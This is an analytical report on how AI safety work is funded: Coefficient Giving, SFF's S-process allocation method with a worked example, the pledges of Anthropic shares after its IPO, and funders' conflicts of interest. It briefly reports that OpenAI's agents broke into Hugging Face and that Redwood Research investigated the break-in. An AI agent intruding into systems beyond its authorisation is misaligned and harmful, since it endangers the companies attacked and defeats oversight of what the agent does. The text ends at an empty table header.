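Coefficient usually finds its grantees itself. Of its 119 staff who work on grants, 43 are on teams that focus on AI. They look for problems that need attention and people who could work on them, then examine those people's plans and budgets. If senior colleagues accept the case for a grant, Coefficient recommends it to the donors, who nearly always agree.

Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the organisation, explained the reasoning in a 2016 essay on what he called hits-based giving, in which most grants can achieve little as long as a few achieve an enormous amount. One of his examples was Katharine McCormick, who paid for much of the research behind the contraceptive pill. He thought a funder who demanded strong evidence or expert agreement beforehand would miss many of the best opportunities, since other people would usually have funded those with strong evidence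 already. This approach relies on the judgement of staff who know a subject well, and it's hard for anyone else to check that judgement because most grants are expected to fail even if the staff choose well.

The method suits large grants. Coefficient's AI fund made 189 grants in 2025, averaging $1.7 million, while SFF's 88 grants averaged about $390,000. One of Coefficient's largest grants goes to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they work against their users. In 2026 Redwood investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) says that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant. Manifund puts the grant at more than $70 million over two years, which is consistent with Stan's figure if that figure covers one year.

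A grant that large means Redwood doesn't need OpenAI's money, so it can criticise the company. But if Coefficient stopped funding it, Redwood would have to find tens of millions of dollars a year elsewhere. Of the other listed funders, only Longview gave enough in total in 2025 to cover that.

People whom Coefficient's staff don't know have a harder time getting grants. They can apply through its open calls for training programmes, events and other work to build the field, and Coefficient promises a decision within three months. In September 2026 it also launched Project Tailwind, a call offering founders of new AI safety organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million. That month it handed its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot, which decides on career grants of up to $200,000 in 12 days on average.

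### How the S-process divides a budget

In the S-process, each evaluator draws a curve for each applicant showing how valuable the next dollar would be at every level of funding. The curve normally slopes downwards, because a group will spend its first $100,000 on the work that matters most. The software gives the next dollar to the applicant whose curve is highest at its current level of funding, then repeats this until the budget runs out.

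Suppose an evaluator has $1 million to divide between two applicants, A and B. The first dollar to A is worth 10 points, and the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line to 0 at $1 million. For B, it falls from 6 points to 0 at $1.2 million. With grants of *a* and *b* million dollars, the next dollar is worth 10 − 10*a* points at A and 6 − 5*b* points at B.

The software gives A the first $400,000, because until then the next dollar to A is worth more than 6 points, the value of B's first dollar. After that, it divides the money so that the next dollar is worth the same at either. B's curve is half as steep, so B gets two dollars for each one that goes to A. When the money runs out, A has $600,000 and B has $400,000, and another dollar would be worth 4 points at either.

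| Division of $1 million | Value from A | Value from B | Total, in millions of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to A | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Half each | 3.75 | 2.38 | 6.13 |
| S-process | 4.20 | 2.00 | 6.20 |

If the curves are right, no division does better than the S-process's. But here it beats an even split by only about 1%, so the quality of the estimates matters much more than the software. If B's first dollar is worth 2 points instead of 6, the S-process's division produces 4.87 million points, less than giving everything to A would.

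SFF's evaluators have little time to get the estimates right. All twelve in 2025 were part-time. One of them, Mowshowitz (2025), writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he worked well beyond the required hours that year and still could not seriously investigate every promising application, so he had to rely heavily on rules of thumb.

SFF treats evaluators much like applicants when it combines their judgments. The donor draws a curve for each evaluator showing how much he values letting that person direct the next dollar. If Tallinn gave two evaluators the same curves as A and B, the first would direct $600,000 of a $1 million budget and the second $400,000. The software allocates the money in small steps. At each step, an evaluator's money goes to the applicant that person most values funding further, given what each applicant has already received, so two evaluators who like the same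 group don't pay for it twice.

One enthusiastic evaluator can therefore get a group funded even if the others see no value in it. Most committees would reject such a group or agree on a small compromise grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also adds an artificial evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which uses the average of everyone's curves and so favours groups that many evaluators like. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows both effects. SecureBio, which works on biological threats, got all of its $754,000 from the six evaluators on the main track. FAR AI, a research group, got $676,000 of its $919,000 through the Synthetic Mean Recommender.

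An evaluator who expects colleagues to fund a popular group can try to exploit the method by rating that group low and saving money for a personal favourite. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, admits that people can game the system somewhat but thinks their colleagues would easily notice, because evaluators read each other's estimates. He has been an SFF evaluator four times and knows the method well, but he also has an interest in defending it.

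SFF guarantees an evaluation to any applicant who wins a Speculation Grant, a faster award from one of about 40 people with budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 each. More than 95% of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had won one of these grants. After the evaluation, the donor can adjust the final amounts, so Tallinn makes the final funding decision as well as deciding how much to trust each evaluator.

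The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also tries to bring in other donors. It made $9.7 million of its 2025 recommendations as matching pledges, which pay out only when the recipient raises money elsewhere. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists the grants its evaluators would have made with a larger budget, so that other donors can use the evaluators' work.

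Lightcone Commons uses the same method for several donors at once. Anyone who gives at least $100,000 a year can take part, choose which evaluators to follow and bring in others. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, announced it in July 2026 and expected $15 million to $25 million for the first round, a forecast that has since grown to $45 million. The platform charges donors a fee of 5% on top of their grants, and 2 percentage points of that go to the evaluators. An evaluator therefore earns up to $20,000 for directing $1 million, but less for advising donors to keep their money. The FTX Future Fund had the same drawback, because it also paid its regrantors partly by volume.

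### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round

On 30 September 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) announced the results of its largest round so far. After revisions, it recommended $63.13 million in 115 grants to 114 organisations, with $34.10 million from Tallinn and $29.03 million from Moskovitz. SFF had already worked with both Tallinn and FLI in the second half of 2023, although Manifund calls the 2026 round its first for more than one funder.

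The two donors can value the same project very differently. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant list includes $30,000 for a conference on category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, with $4,000 from Tallinn and $26,000 from Moskovitz.

SFF divides its evaluators among a main track, a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track. Freedom Track evaluators look for ways to avoid concentrated authority, and Fairness Track evaluators look for ways to give more power to people who have little.

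| Evaluators | 2025 estimate | 2025 result | 2026 estimate | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track (6 people) | $6–12 million | $14.97 million | $10–20 million | $13.49 million |
| Freedom Track (3 people) | $2–4 million | $13.99 million | $2–4 million | $31.22 million |
| Fairness Track (3 people) | $2–4 million | $1.80 million | $2–4 million | $8.02 million |
| Average of all | None | $3.58 million | None | $10.40 million |
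| Total | $10–20 million | $34.33 million | $14–28 million | $63.13 million |

Three people on the Freedom Track thus directed about half of the 2026 money, nearly eight times the top of SFF's estimate for their track, most likely because the donors gave them high curves. That money didn't necessarily go to projects about freedom, since evaluators on every track can support any eligible application. In 2025, only $1.11 million went to applications that aimed at freedom alone.

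The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and later results show that its grant totals have exceeded its estimates in every round since late 2022. The estimates may be cautious, or the donors may give more once they have seen the applications. Either way, a charity that used the published range to judge its chances would have been too pessimistic.

Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs SFF's grant process, can refuse to handle a grant if it thinks the possible harm outweighs the benefit. In 2026 it refused some applications that evaluators had wanted to fund. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that the process had created "confusion and uncertainty", "backlash from some Evaluators" and "delays in grant decisions". SFC says it doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that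 would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

SFC might want a veto because, under this method, an evaluator who thinks a project is useless or dangerous can decline to fund it but can't stop an enthusiastic colleague from funding it. When twelve people can each fund a risky campaign, the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens. A veto solves this, but it gives a company's staff power over evaluators the donors chose.

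SFC invited a panel of outside organisations to review 30 to 35 disputed grants, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026). The organisations, which SFC had funded or worked with before, could give a positive or negative opinion or abstain. SFC first told evaluators that the panel could approve or veto grants. It later called this a miscommunication, for which Ashkie took responsibility, and said the opinions were never binding.

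Nine organisations took part, but only four agreed to let SFC name them: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. In 2025, SFF had recommended money for all four except the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Groups in the same field know a good deal about each other's work, but they compete for the same money. An applicant cannot answer a competitor's objection without knowing who made it, and SFC shares individual opinions only with its staff and donors.

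On 3 October, three days after the announcement, SFF withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on the theory of AI alignment. It said it had learned of public statements by him that were "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". He had already received a Speculation Grant, but the donors would not pay the rest. SFF had recommended $258,000 for his research a year earlier. Donors are free to choose whom they support, but checking before the announcement would have been kinder to him and less awkward for SFF. The case also gives grantees a reason to be careful about what they say in public on any subject.

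### How a donor's taste shapes the field

At Coefficient the donors accept advice on particular grants, but they decide which subjects the staff may fund. In mid-2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several smaller areas, but it did not publish a full list. People who depended on its money understood the list to include work on wild animals, farmed invertebrates such as shrimp, and the possible sentience of AI systems. Good Ventures also seemed to rule out funding some right-leaning policy groups and parts of the community around LessWrong, including MIRI and Lightcone Infrastructure.

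Moskovitz wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that each area he funds takes his energy and attention as well as his money. He did not want to explain individual decisions because he thought critics would attack any further details he gave. It is understandable for a private person to stop giving for this reason, but it meant that researchers lost the field's largest funder, and better research could not have prevented that.

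SFF filled part of the gap. In 2025 it recommended $1.61 million for MIRI, $1.31 million for Lightcone Infrastructure and $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. But $1.39 million of the MIRI recommendation was a matching pledge, so MIRI had to raise money from other donors to receive it.

A year later Moskovitz himself put $29 million into SFF's round and agreed to help fund Lightcone Commons. Outside evaluators may suit him better because using them takes less of his attention and he doesn't have to defend each choice as his own.

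Tallinn's preferences are easier to find because he publishes them. Liron Shapira, an evaluator in the 2026 round who hosts a podcast about AI risk, summarises them in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (2026). Some of the work Tallinn wants to fund would restrict AI through measures such as certificates for large data centres, speed limits on training, liability laws and a global off switch. The rest would make AI safer or more useful if it arrives anyway, including hardware that can report on a system or shut it down, and ways to improve people's collective intelligence.

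These preferences have led to new programmes. In 2024 SFF held a separate $4.1 million round for hardware that could enforce rules on how people use AI chips. In 2026 it announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for AI companies that inspect each other's security before releasing a model. Tallinn promised at least $5 million of it. Very few people worked on either idea, and the programmes gave researchers who wanted to start an obvious funder. But if Tallinn is wrong about which safeguards can work, his money will have drawn people away from better ones.

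SFF's evaluators also have their own preferences. About $29 million of SFF's $34.3 million in 2025 funding went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Biosecurity came next with about $2.5 million.

Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors studied where such preferences come from in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They looked at how people in AI safety form their views through online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce each other and have produced a community with its own standards for what counts as knowledge. A student might discover AI risk on a forum, get career advice from someone who reads it, win an essay prize and then receive a grant. At each step, the judges already share most of the student's assumptions,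 and the same few donors often provide the money.

SFF's list of evaluators supports this picture. Two of the six people on its 2025 Main Track, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were leaders of MIRI, itself an applicant. They don't seem to have used their position to enrich MIRI, since only $46,000 of its $1.61 million came from their track and the rest from the Freedom Track. This weakens the suspicion of favouritism more than it weakens Ahmed's argument, because Mowshowitz, one of the three Freedom Track evaluators, belongs to the same circle. He and Soares are also evaluators for Lightcone Commons, alongside Habryka and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

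The community's conclusions can be true even though its members share a background. Physicists also train, fund and review each other, but they can usually settle a dispute with an experiment. Nobody can run an experiment on whether advanced AI will escape human control, so disagreement among the people who choose grants is more valuable in AI safety. The Fairness Track is a modest attempt to provide some. Its 2025 evaluators included Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the social effects of AI at Hugging Face, and it paid for a Cornell laboratory on responsible AI that no other track supported. Its budget more than quadrupled in 2026, when it made up about 13% of the round.

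### Speed and unpopular work

Defenders of concentrated giving say that one rich donor can act quickly and pay for work that a committee would find too strange. The field's early history supports the second claim. The European Research Council turned down the founders of Cambridge's existential risk centre, while Tallinn could make funding decisions on his own.

Private donors are only sometimes faster than public funders. SFF's 2026 applications closed on 22 April and applicants waited until the end of September for results, which is no faster than many public funders. The quickest decisions come from people with small budgets. BlueDot takes five days on average to decide on grants of up to $20,000, and the Speculation Grants exist because SFF's main rounds are slow. In both cases a large donor supplied the money and let other people decide how to spend it. A single donor can arrange this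 quickly, but it works because the donor gives up some control.

A fund with many donors can also be slow. The Long-Term Future Fund, which collected gifts from many people, gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and closed in August 2026. Its outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy. Rich people who give directly avoid this friction because they have no institution that could object to their grants.

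Unpopular work needs a donor who doesn't care what others think, and a second one in case the first loses interest. MIRI and Lightcone survived Good Ventures' withdrawal partly because Tallinn judged them differently. A larger group would have been in more trouble, since SFF's whole 2025 round would have covered about a year of Redwood Research's costs.

Newer funders could make such a loss less serious. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of whom dominates, and accepts no money from the main AI companies or their employees. If it reaches its target of $100 million this year, it will be larger than SFF. Most other large funders are less independent of each other than they look. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes both depend heavily on the value of AI companies, so a crash could make both cut their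 giving at once.

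## How shares in AI companies become donations

Anthropic's stock market listing could make its founders and staff much larger donors than Tallinn or Moskovitz. The seven founders alone have promised shares worth about $113 billion at the offer price. That is roughly sixty times what Manifund expects all AI safety funders together to give in 2026. Very little of the promised money is cash yet, and nobody knows how much of it will go to AI safety.

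### From stock to grant

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares that vest, meaning employees earn them gradually, usually over about four years. Someone who leaves halfway through loses the shares they haven't yet earned, including any they had promised to charity.

KSL reports that a lock-up prevents many Anthropic employees from selling or giving away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. According to the German article *Anthropic Aktie*, staff who aren't founders could sell up to 10% on the first day of trading. More shares become available on 15 December and in January and February, but the largest batch, about 3 billion shares, becomes available only after the company reports its results for the first quarter of 2027, or on 17 May at the latest. Founders may sell up to 29% of their holdings at that point, according to *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), a later article from the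 same site. They may have to wait until a year after the listing to sell the rest.

A promise to donate shares becomes binding when the owner transfers them to a foundation or a donor-advised fund. Until then the owner can usually back out, because a general promise to give money away gives no particular charity a legal claim.

The charity then usually sells the shares without paying the federal tax that could take almost a quarter of a founder's gain. A stock market listing also makes giving to a private foundation more attractive, because a donor who gives a foundation shares in an unlisted company can generally deduct only what the shares cost, which may be next to nothing for a founder.

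The last step is a grant to a group that does the work. A gift to a donor-advised fund commits the money to charity but doesn't determine when it will be granted or to which charity. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting, notes that this could limit the money's early effect.

Some staff could have given sooner. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy shares back from current and former employees with at least two years' service, up to 20% of their holdings and $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The price was $5.61 a share after adjusting for the later split, so shares sold for $2 million then would be worth $29.6 million at the offer price. That is a strong argument for having waited, though not a conclusive one, since a charity that expects ten times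 as many donations next year may get more out of an extra dollar now.

### The founders' 80%

The amended prospectus, as reported by Financial Express, lists between 241 million and 245 million shares for each founder, and 1.70 billion for all of them together. At $83 a share, the total is worth $141.2 billion, and 80% of that is $113.0 billion. KSL's figure of $112 billion is slightly lower, perhaps because the prospectus includes options and some shares that Dario Amodei can vote but does not own.

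The Associated Press described the pledge as 80% of wealth in *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), but as 80% of equity a month later in a story on KSL's site. The difference matters once a founder starts to sell. Amodei sold almost 3.4 million shares for $280 million in the offering and kept about 239 million shares, including those in trusts, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic stock falls below $83 IPO price days after record debut* (2026). If he pledged 80% of his wealth, the pledge covers about $224 million of that money before tax, but if he pledged only shares he still holds, it covers none of it.

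The pledge's value changes with the share price. On the day of the listing the price reached $115.10, making the pledge worth $157 billion. Six days later it fell to $73.85, according to finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy Before Its Dec. 15 Share Unlock?* (2026), and the pledge was worth $101 billion. By 30 November the price had recovered to about $106. Founders who promise a percentage don't have to make up the difference when the price falls, so the charities bear that risk.

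### How Anthropic matches its employees' gifts

Anthropic's other employees can also pledge shares to charity, and about half of them do. The company matches their donations with its own shares. In its job advertisements, it first offered a three-to-one match on up to half of an employee's equity grant. By 2024 it was offering a one-to-one match on up to a quarter. Employees who joined early keep the three-to-one match.

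Anthropic's new matching terms are far less generous. Under the old ones, an employee with 100,000 shares could pledge 50,000 and Anthropic would add 150,000, so charities would receive 200,000 shares, twice the employee's entire grant. Under the new ones, the employee can pledge 25,000 and Anthropic adds 25,000, so charities receive a quarter as much. Extending the old offer to everyone would have been very expensive, since Anthropic has grown from just over 800 employees in the spring of 2025 to about 5,300 now.

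Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September 2026. TechCrunch estimates that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that the company will add about $53 billion, or $2.30 for each dollar pledged. If both figures are right, roughly two-thirds of the pledged value comes from employees on the old matching terms.

Anthropic pays for the match in non-voting Class N shares instead of cash, which reduces everyone else's percentage of the company by about 3%. In the third quarter, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million but reported an adjusted profit of $2.46 billion. The adjusted figure excludes charitable contributions of this kind and pay in shares, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*.

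Anthropic's contribution depends on the employee's own gift, so if someone on the old terms keeps $1 million, charities lose $4 million. That is a good reason to honour the pledge, but it also means total donations could fall a great deal if a few early employees change their minds.

### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that on 18 October 2026 Anthropic said it would also put 5% of its shares, nearly 850 million, into a new Public Benefit Fund if its shareholders approved. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half. Anthropic did not say at first what starting value it would use, but UA.News now reports that it is the offer price, so the first addition could come at $124.50 a share.

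The fund could give to nonprofits, pay particular groups of people directly, or help workers who lose their jobs to AI. Anthropic has ruled out using its shares for lobbying or political donations. UA.News describes $200 million for studying AI's effect on workers as the fund's first commitment, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* says Anthropic had promised the money earlier. Elon Musk suggested giving the shares directly to the public.

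None of these examples is AI safety research. Anthropic says its own safety research belongs in the business because it has commercial as well as public value, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*. The fund could still make safety grants, but it would be rash to count its shares as money for AI safety.

Anthropic has promised to explain later who will govern the fund. When it announced the plan, it also hadn't said who would be eligible for money, when payments would start or whether there was a limit on the fund's stake. The fund will be a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so the people who run it will ultimately answer to Anthropic's board unless Anthropic gives up some of its control. Unlike a transfer to a foundation, putting shares into the fund is therefore not a completed gift. Anthropic says it chose this form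 for flexibility, and a charity would find it harder to give money to a whole population regardless of need.

The table shows what all four promises are worth at the lowest share price so far, at the offer price and at the price on 30 November. The number of employees' shares is an estimate that assumes TechCrunch used a share price of about $95.

| Promise | Shares | At $73.85 | At $83 | At $106 |
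|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' 80% | 1,361 million | $101 billion | $113 billion | $144 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | 850 million | $63 billion | $71 billion | $90 billion |
| Company match | 550 million | $41 billion | $46 billion | $58 billion |
| Employees' pledges | 240 million | $18 billion | $20 billion | $25 billion |

The promises come to about $250 billion at the offer price. TechCrunch's widely repeated total of $156 billion covers only the last three rows, so it leaves out the largest promise.

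Together the four promises cover about 3 billion shares, three times as many as Anthropic sold in the offering, and selling that many could lower the price. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that even the expectation of sales by existing holders could do so, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. But the market for these shares is much deeper than the one FLI faced when it sold Vitalik Buterin's tokens. Investors have traded about 323 million Anthropic shares on an average day, so charities that sold over several years would probably get close to the market price.

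### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation already owns its OpenAI shares, so it does not depend on anyone keeping a pledge. Its difficulty is turning the shares into grants. By late September 2026, it had announced seven commitments worth $815 million, approved more than $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million, according to an Inside Philanthropy count cited by Manifund. The Foundation's goal of $1 billion in a year is for approved grant agreements, so it could reach the goal long before charities receive the money.

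Only part of this is for AI safety. The Foundation's other main programmes fund medical research and civil society, and it is developing another on AI's economic effects. The programme it calls AI resilience includes defences against biological and computer attacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effect on young people. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs this work with a team that the Foundation described in August as still small.

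By 1 November the Foundation still hadn't named the recipients of the resilience grants it was finalising in June, and AI safety groups had no way to apply to it for funding. Until it names them, outsiders can't tell how much of the money is meant to prevent a loss of control over AI and how much is for other work, such as detecting new viruses.

### Macroscopic

The Center for Emerging Risk Research, which invested in Anthropic's first two rounds, is now a grantmaker called Macroscopic. Ruairí Donnelly, Jonas Vollmer, David Althaus and Daniel Kestenholz founded it in Switzerland in 2019, and it was called Polaris Ventures for a time. Its AI grants cover misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between advanced systems. It also funds animal welfare and work on reason and democracy. It plans to give up to $100 million across all these subjects this year, in grants of $100,000 to $15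 million, and it still invests in companies.

There is no public figure for how much of this comes from Macroscopic's Anthropic shares, but they could easily account for a great deal. Investors in the first round paid the equivalent of 26 cents a share, so $1 million invested then would have been worth $319 million at the offer price if the investor had sold nothing. But Macroscopic must have had other money in 2021 to make the investment. The lock-up makes it unlikely that sales since the listing have paid for much of this year's giving. If Anthropic shares did pay for it, Macroscopic probably sold them privately before the listing.

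### How much will reach AI safety

Nan Ransohoff, who runs work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May that the value of the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to what people intend to give. If 5% of that went to AI safety, it would equal all the funding Manifund expects the field to receive in 2026. But people often give later than they intend, or not at all. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects AI donors to move faster than earlier ones because they think the technology is both very dangerous and very promising.

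Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, agrees that they will give quickly. Daffy provides donor-advised funds and works with Anthropic, so he has a commercial reason for optimism. Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches donors with scientific projects, is more cautious and says that putting philanthropic money to use is hard.

People also disagree about which causes will benefit. TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest that groups linked to effective altruism and AI safety will receive much of the money. The philosopher Peter Singer hopes a great deal of it will go to relieving extreme poverty. Cameron Meyer Shorb of the Wild Animal Initiative expects "quite a bit" of new support for animals. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent says at least one founder plans to give to the Trump Accounts, a US government savings scheme for children.

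Even donations to effective altruist causes may not go to AI, as Moskovitz and Tuna's giving to global health shows. Anthropic may also have fewer committed effective altruists than its reputation suggests. Dagens PS cites a Financial Times count of more than 60 current and former employees who have promised at least 10% of their income through Giving What We Can. That is equal to only about 1% of the current workforce, but they may own a much larger share of the stock if many of them joined early.

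The scenarios below start with the $179 billion that founders, employees and the match would provide at the offer price, and leave out the Public Benefit Fund. The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the promised stock that reaches charities or donor-advised funds | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Part of that money they pay out each year | 5% | 10% | 15% |
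| Part of those payments that goes to AI safety | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| **AI safety grants per year** | **$0.2 billion** | **$2.1 billion** | **$9.7 billion** |

The high result is more than forty times the low one, while the highest share price since the listing is only about 1.6 times the lowest. The owners' decisions about their shares therefore matter more to AI safety groups than the price swings so far, although a lasting collapse in the price would reduce what the owners can afford to give.

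### How recipients are preparing

GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has spent months looking for what would stop it from growing quickly. One obstacle is that some recipients have no phone. GiveDirectly offers them one for about $15, which it usually deducts from the first payment, and this year it raised money to build a supply chain for many more phones. Its head, Nick Allardice, says he is cautiously optimistic.

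In July, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion because it expects much more money for global health. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that month that Coefficient might grow a lot but he didn't expect it to dominate. In October, it appointed a managing director to expand its advice to other rich donors.

AI safety has a harder problem, because few of its organisations could spend hundreds of millions of dollars well. In July 2026 a small fund called grantmaking.ai gave $1 million to 33 of its 581 applicants, an average of about $30,000 each. Its reviewers had endorsed 91 applicants. If those 91 included all 33 recipients, funding the other 58 at the same average would have cost less than $2 million. Good small projects go without money, but a large donor could fund all of them with a single grant. This helps explain why Coefficient is now looking for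 founders of new organisations that might one day spend $200 million. BlueDot Impact has grown from six staff to twenty in six months and plans to reach about fifty within a year.

Charities also have to decide how to approach the new donors. Shorb has spoken to a couple of Anthropic employees but thinks his contacts with their philanthropic advisers may be more useful. He told the Associated Press that anyone about to become a billionaire will soon have strangers "knocking down their door", so his organisation has tried to be slow and respectful.

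## Funders who hold shares in the companies their grantees judge

A conflict of interest is a risk that what people stand to gain will bias their judgement. The risk exists whether or not anyone acts badly, which is why a judge shouldn't hear her brother's case even if she would decide it fairly. AI safety has many such conflicts, because some of the people who fund independent research on AI companies also own shares in them.

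A funder who owns part of Anthropic loses money if a grantee's report lowers the share price. This conflict of interest is easier to measure than one arising from friendship or marriage, and the funder can remove it by selling the shares. A group that needs its grant renewed may also avoid offending its funder, even if the funder owns no shares and has never asked for anything.

### The shares Moskovitz and Tuna gave away

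Tuna told Forbes India that she and Moskovitz moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Neither the couple nor their foundation owns any of OpenAI.

On the day Anthropic listed its shares, Moskovitz called for the company and its competitors to "slow down and stop racing", in a statement quoted by Matrice Jacobine. Early investors seldom say such things on the day the public starts buying, and if his statement affected the share price, it cost his nonprofit money.

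The transfer ended the couple's personal gain but left a conflict of interest. If the shares pay for grants, the people who choose and receive those grants still benefit when Anthropic does well. Moskovitz has spent years on this giving, so he may care a good deal about money he can't spend on himself.

It is also unclear which nonprofit holds the shares. The couple's spokesman, Mike Levine, declined to tell the Times. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* quotes Moskovitz as saying they are "entirely in our foundation", which suggests Good Ventures. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, has said they did not literally go to Coefficient.

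Overlapping boards weaken the distinction between Good Ventures and Coefficient. The directors of Good Ventures are Tuna, Moskovitz and Divesh Makan, according to the tax returns in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. All three also sit on Coefficient's five-person board, according to Wikipedia's *Coefficient Giving*.

Holding shares in Anthropic but not OpenAI also gives a funder a reason to welcome harsh reports on OpenAI, as well as mild reports on Anthropic, because a damaging report about OpenAI could help Anthropic, its main competitor. This applies to Coefficient's funding of Redwood Research, which investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, though it is not evidence against Redwood's findings.

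### Karnofsky's job and marriage

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in January 2025. He is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. When Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed his ties to OpenAI staff, but much more money is now involved. At the offer price, Amodei's shares were worth about $20 billion. She has promised to give away 80% of her stake, which would leave her with about $4 billion.

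Wikipedia lists Karnofsky as one of Coefficient's directors, along with Berger and the three people who run Good Ventures. Wikipedia is not a strong source for a board's current membership, but if the list is right, an Anthropic employee helps oversee the largest funder of AI safety while his household owns billions of dollars of Anthropic stock. That would be a more direct conflict than Moskovitz's, because the household keeps part of the gain.

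Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, registered for one effective altruism conference in San Francisco. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are. It has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some laboratory staff. SE Gyges (2026) quotes this statement in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. For instance, an accountant can't audit someone she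 lives with.

The comparison is fair, but accountancy has hundreds of thousands of qualified people. Few people know how to test the most advanced AI models, and many of those who do learned by working at an AI laboratory. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. A rule that excluded everyone with a friend at Anthropic would rule out many of these people. A narrower rule, covering partners, housemates and recent colleagues, would be easier to meet.

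### Tallinn's grantees and his shares

Tallinn still owns his Anthropic shares, and he funds at least one of the company's evaluators. SFF, through which he donates, recommended a grant to SecureBio in 2025. SecureBio is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

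Another of Anthropic's evaluators is Faculty, in which Tallinn's investment company held shares in 2020. The consulting firm Accenture now owns Faculty, so that holding may no longer matter, but it illustrates how often the same investor appears in this field.

Tallinn's other spending makes it hard to believe that he funds safety groups to protect his shares. SFF also supports MIRI, which wants an international agreement to stop companies from building superintelligence. Such an agreement would end much of Anthropic's business and could cost him billions of dollars.

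In July 2025 FLI, which Tallinn helps to direct, published safety grades that a panel of outside experts had given to seven AI companies. Anthropic, which Tallinn part-owns, came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. That ranking could suggest bias, but a C+ is a mediocre grade, and no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

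### How the evaluators are paid

METR began as a team at Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center and became independent in 2023. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised $71 million in six months, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). It refuses money from the AI companies whose models it evaluates and from their employees, but accepts free use of their models, including large numbers of tokens, the units of text by which companies usually charge. METR states in its conflict policy that it has never taken payment for an assessment that identifies a company.

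These rules are stricter than those for financial auditors, who take their fees from the company they audit. But they don't exclude an investor who has never worked at an AI company. Infobae lists Schmidt Sciences among METR's funders, so METR has at least one funder with a link to Anthropic's early shareholders. The funding is probably modest, given how little Schmidt Sciences spends on AI safety.

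Infobae also names the Sijbrandij Foundation, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts. Now that anyone can buy Anthropic shares, large endowments will probably own some through index funds. Evaluators can't realistically refuse every donor with a small indirect holding, but they could ask donors to disclose large ones.

Anthropic's evaluators have different terms, which CNA reports in part from Reuters.

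| Evaluator | Who pays | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
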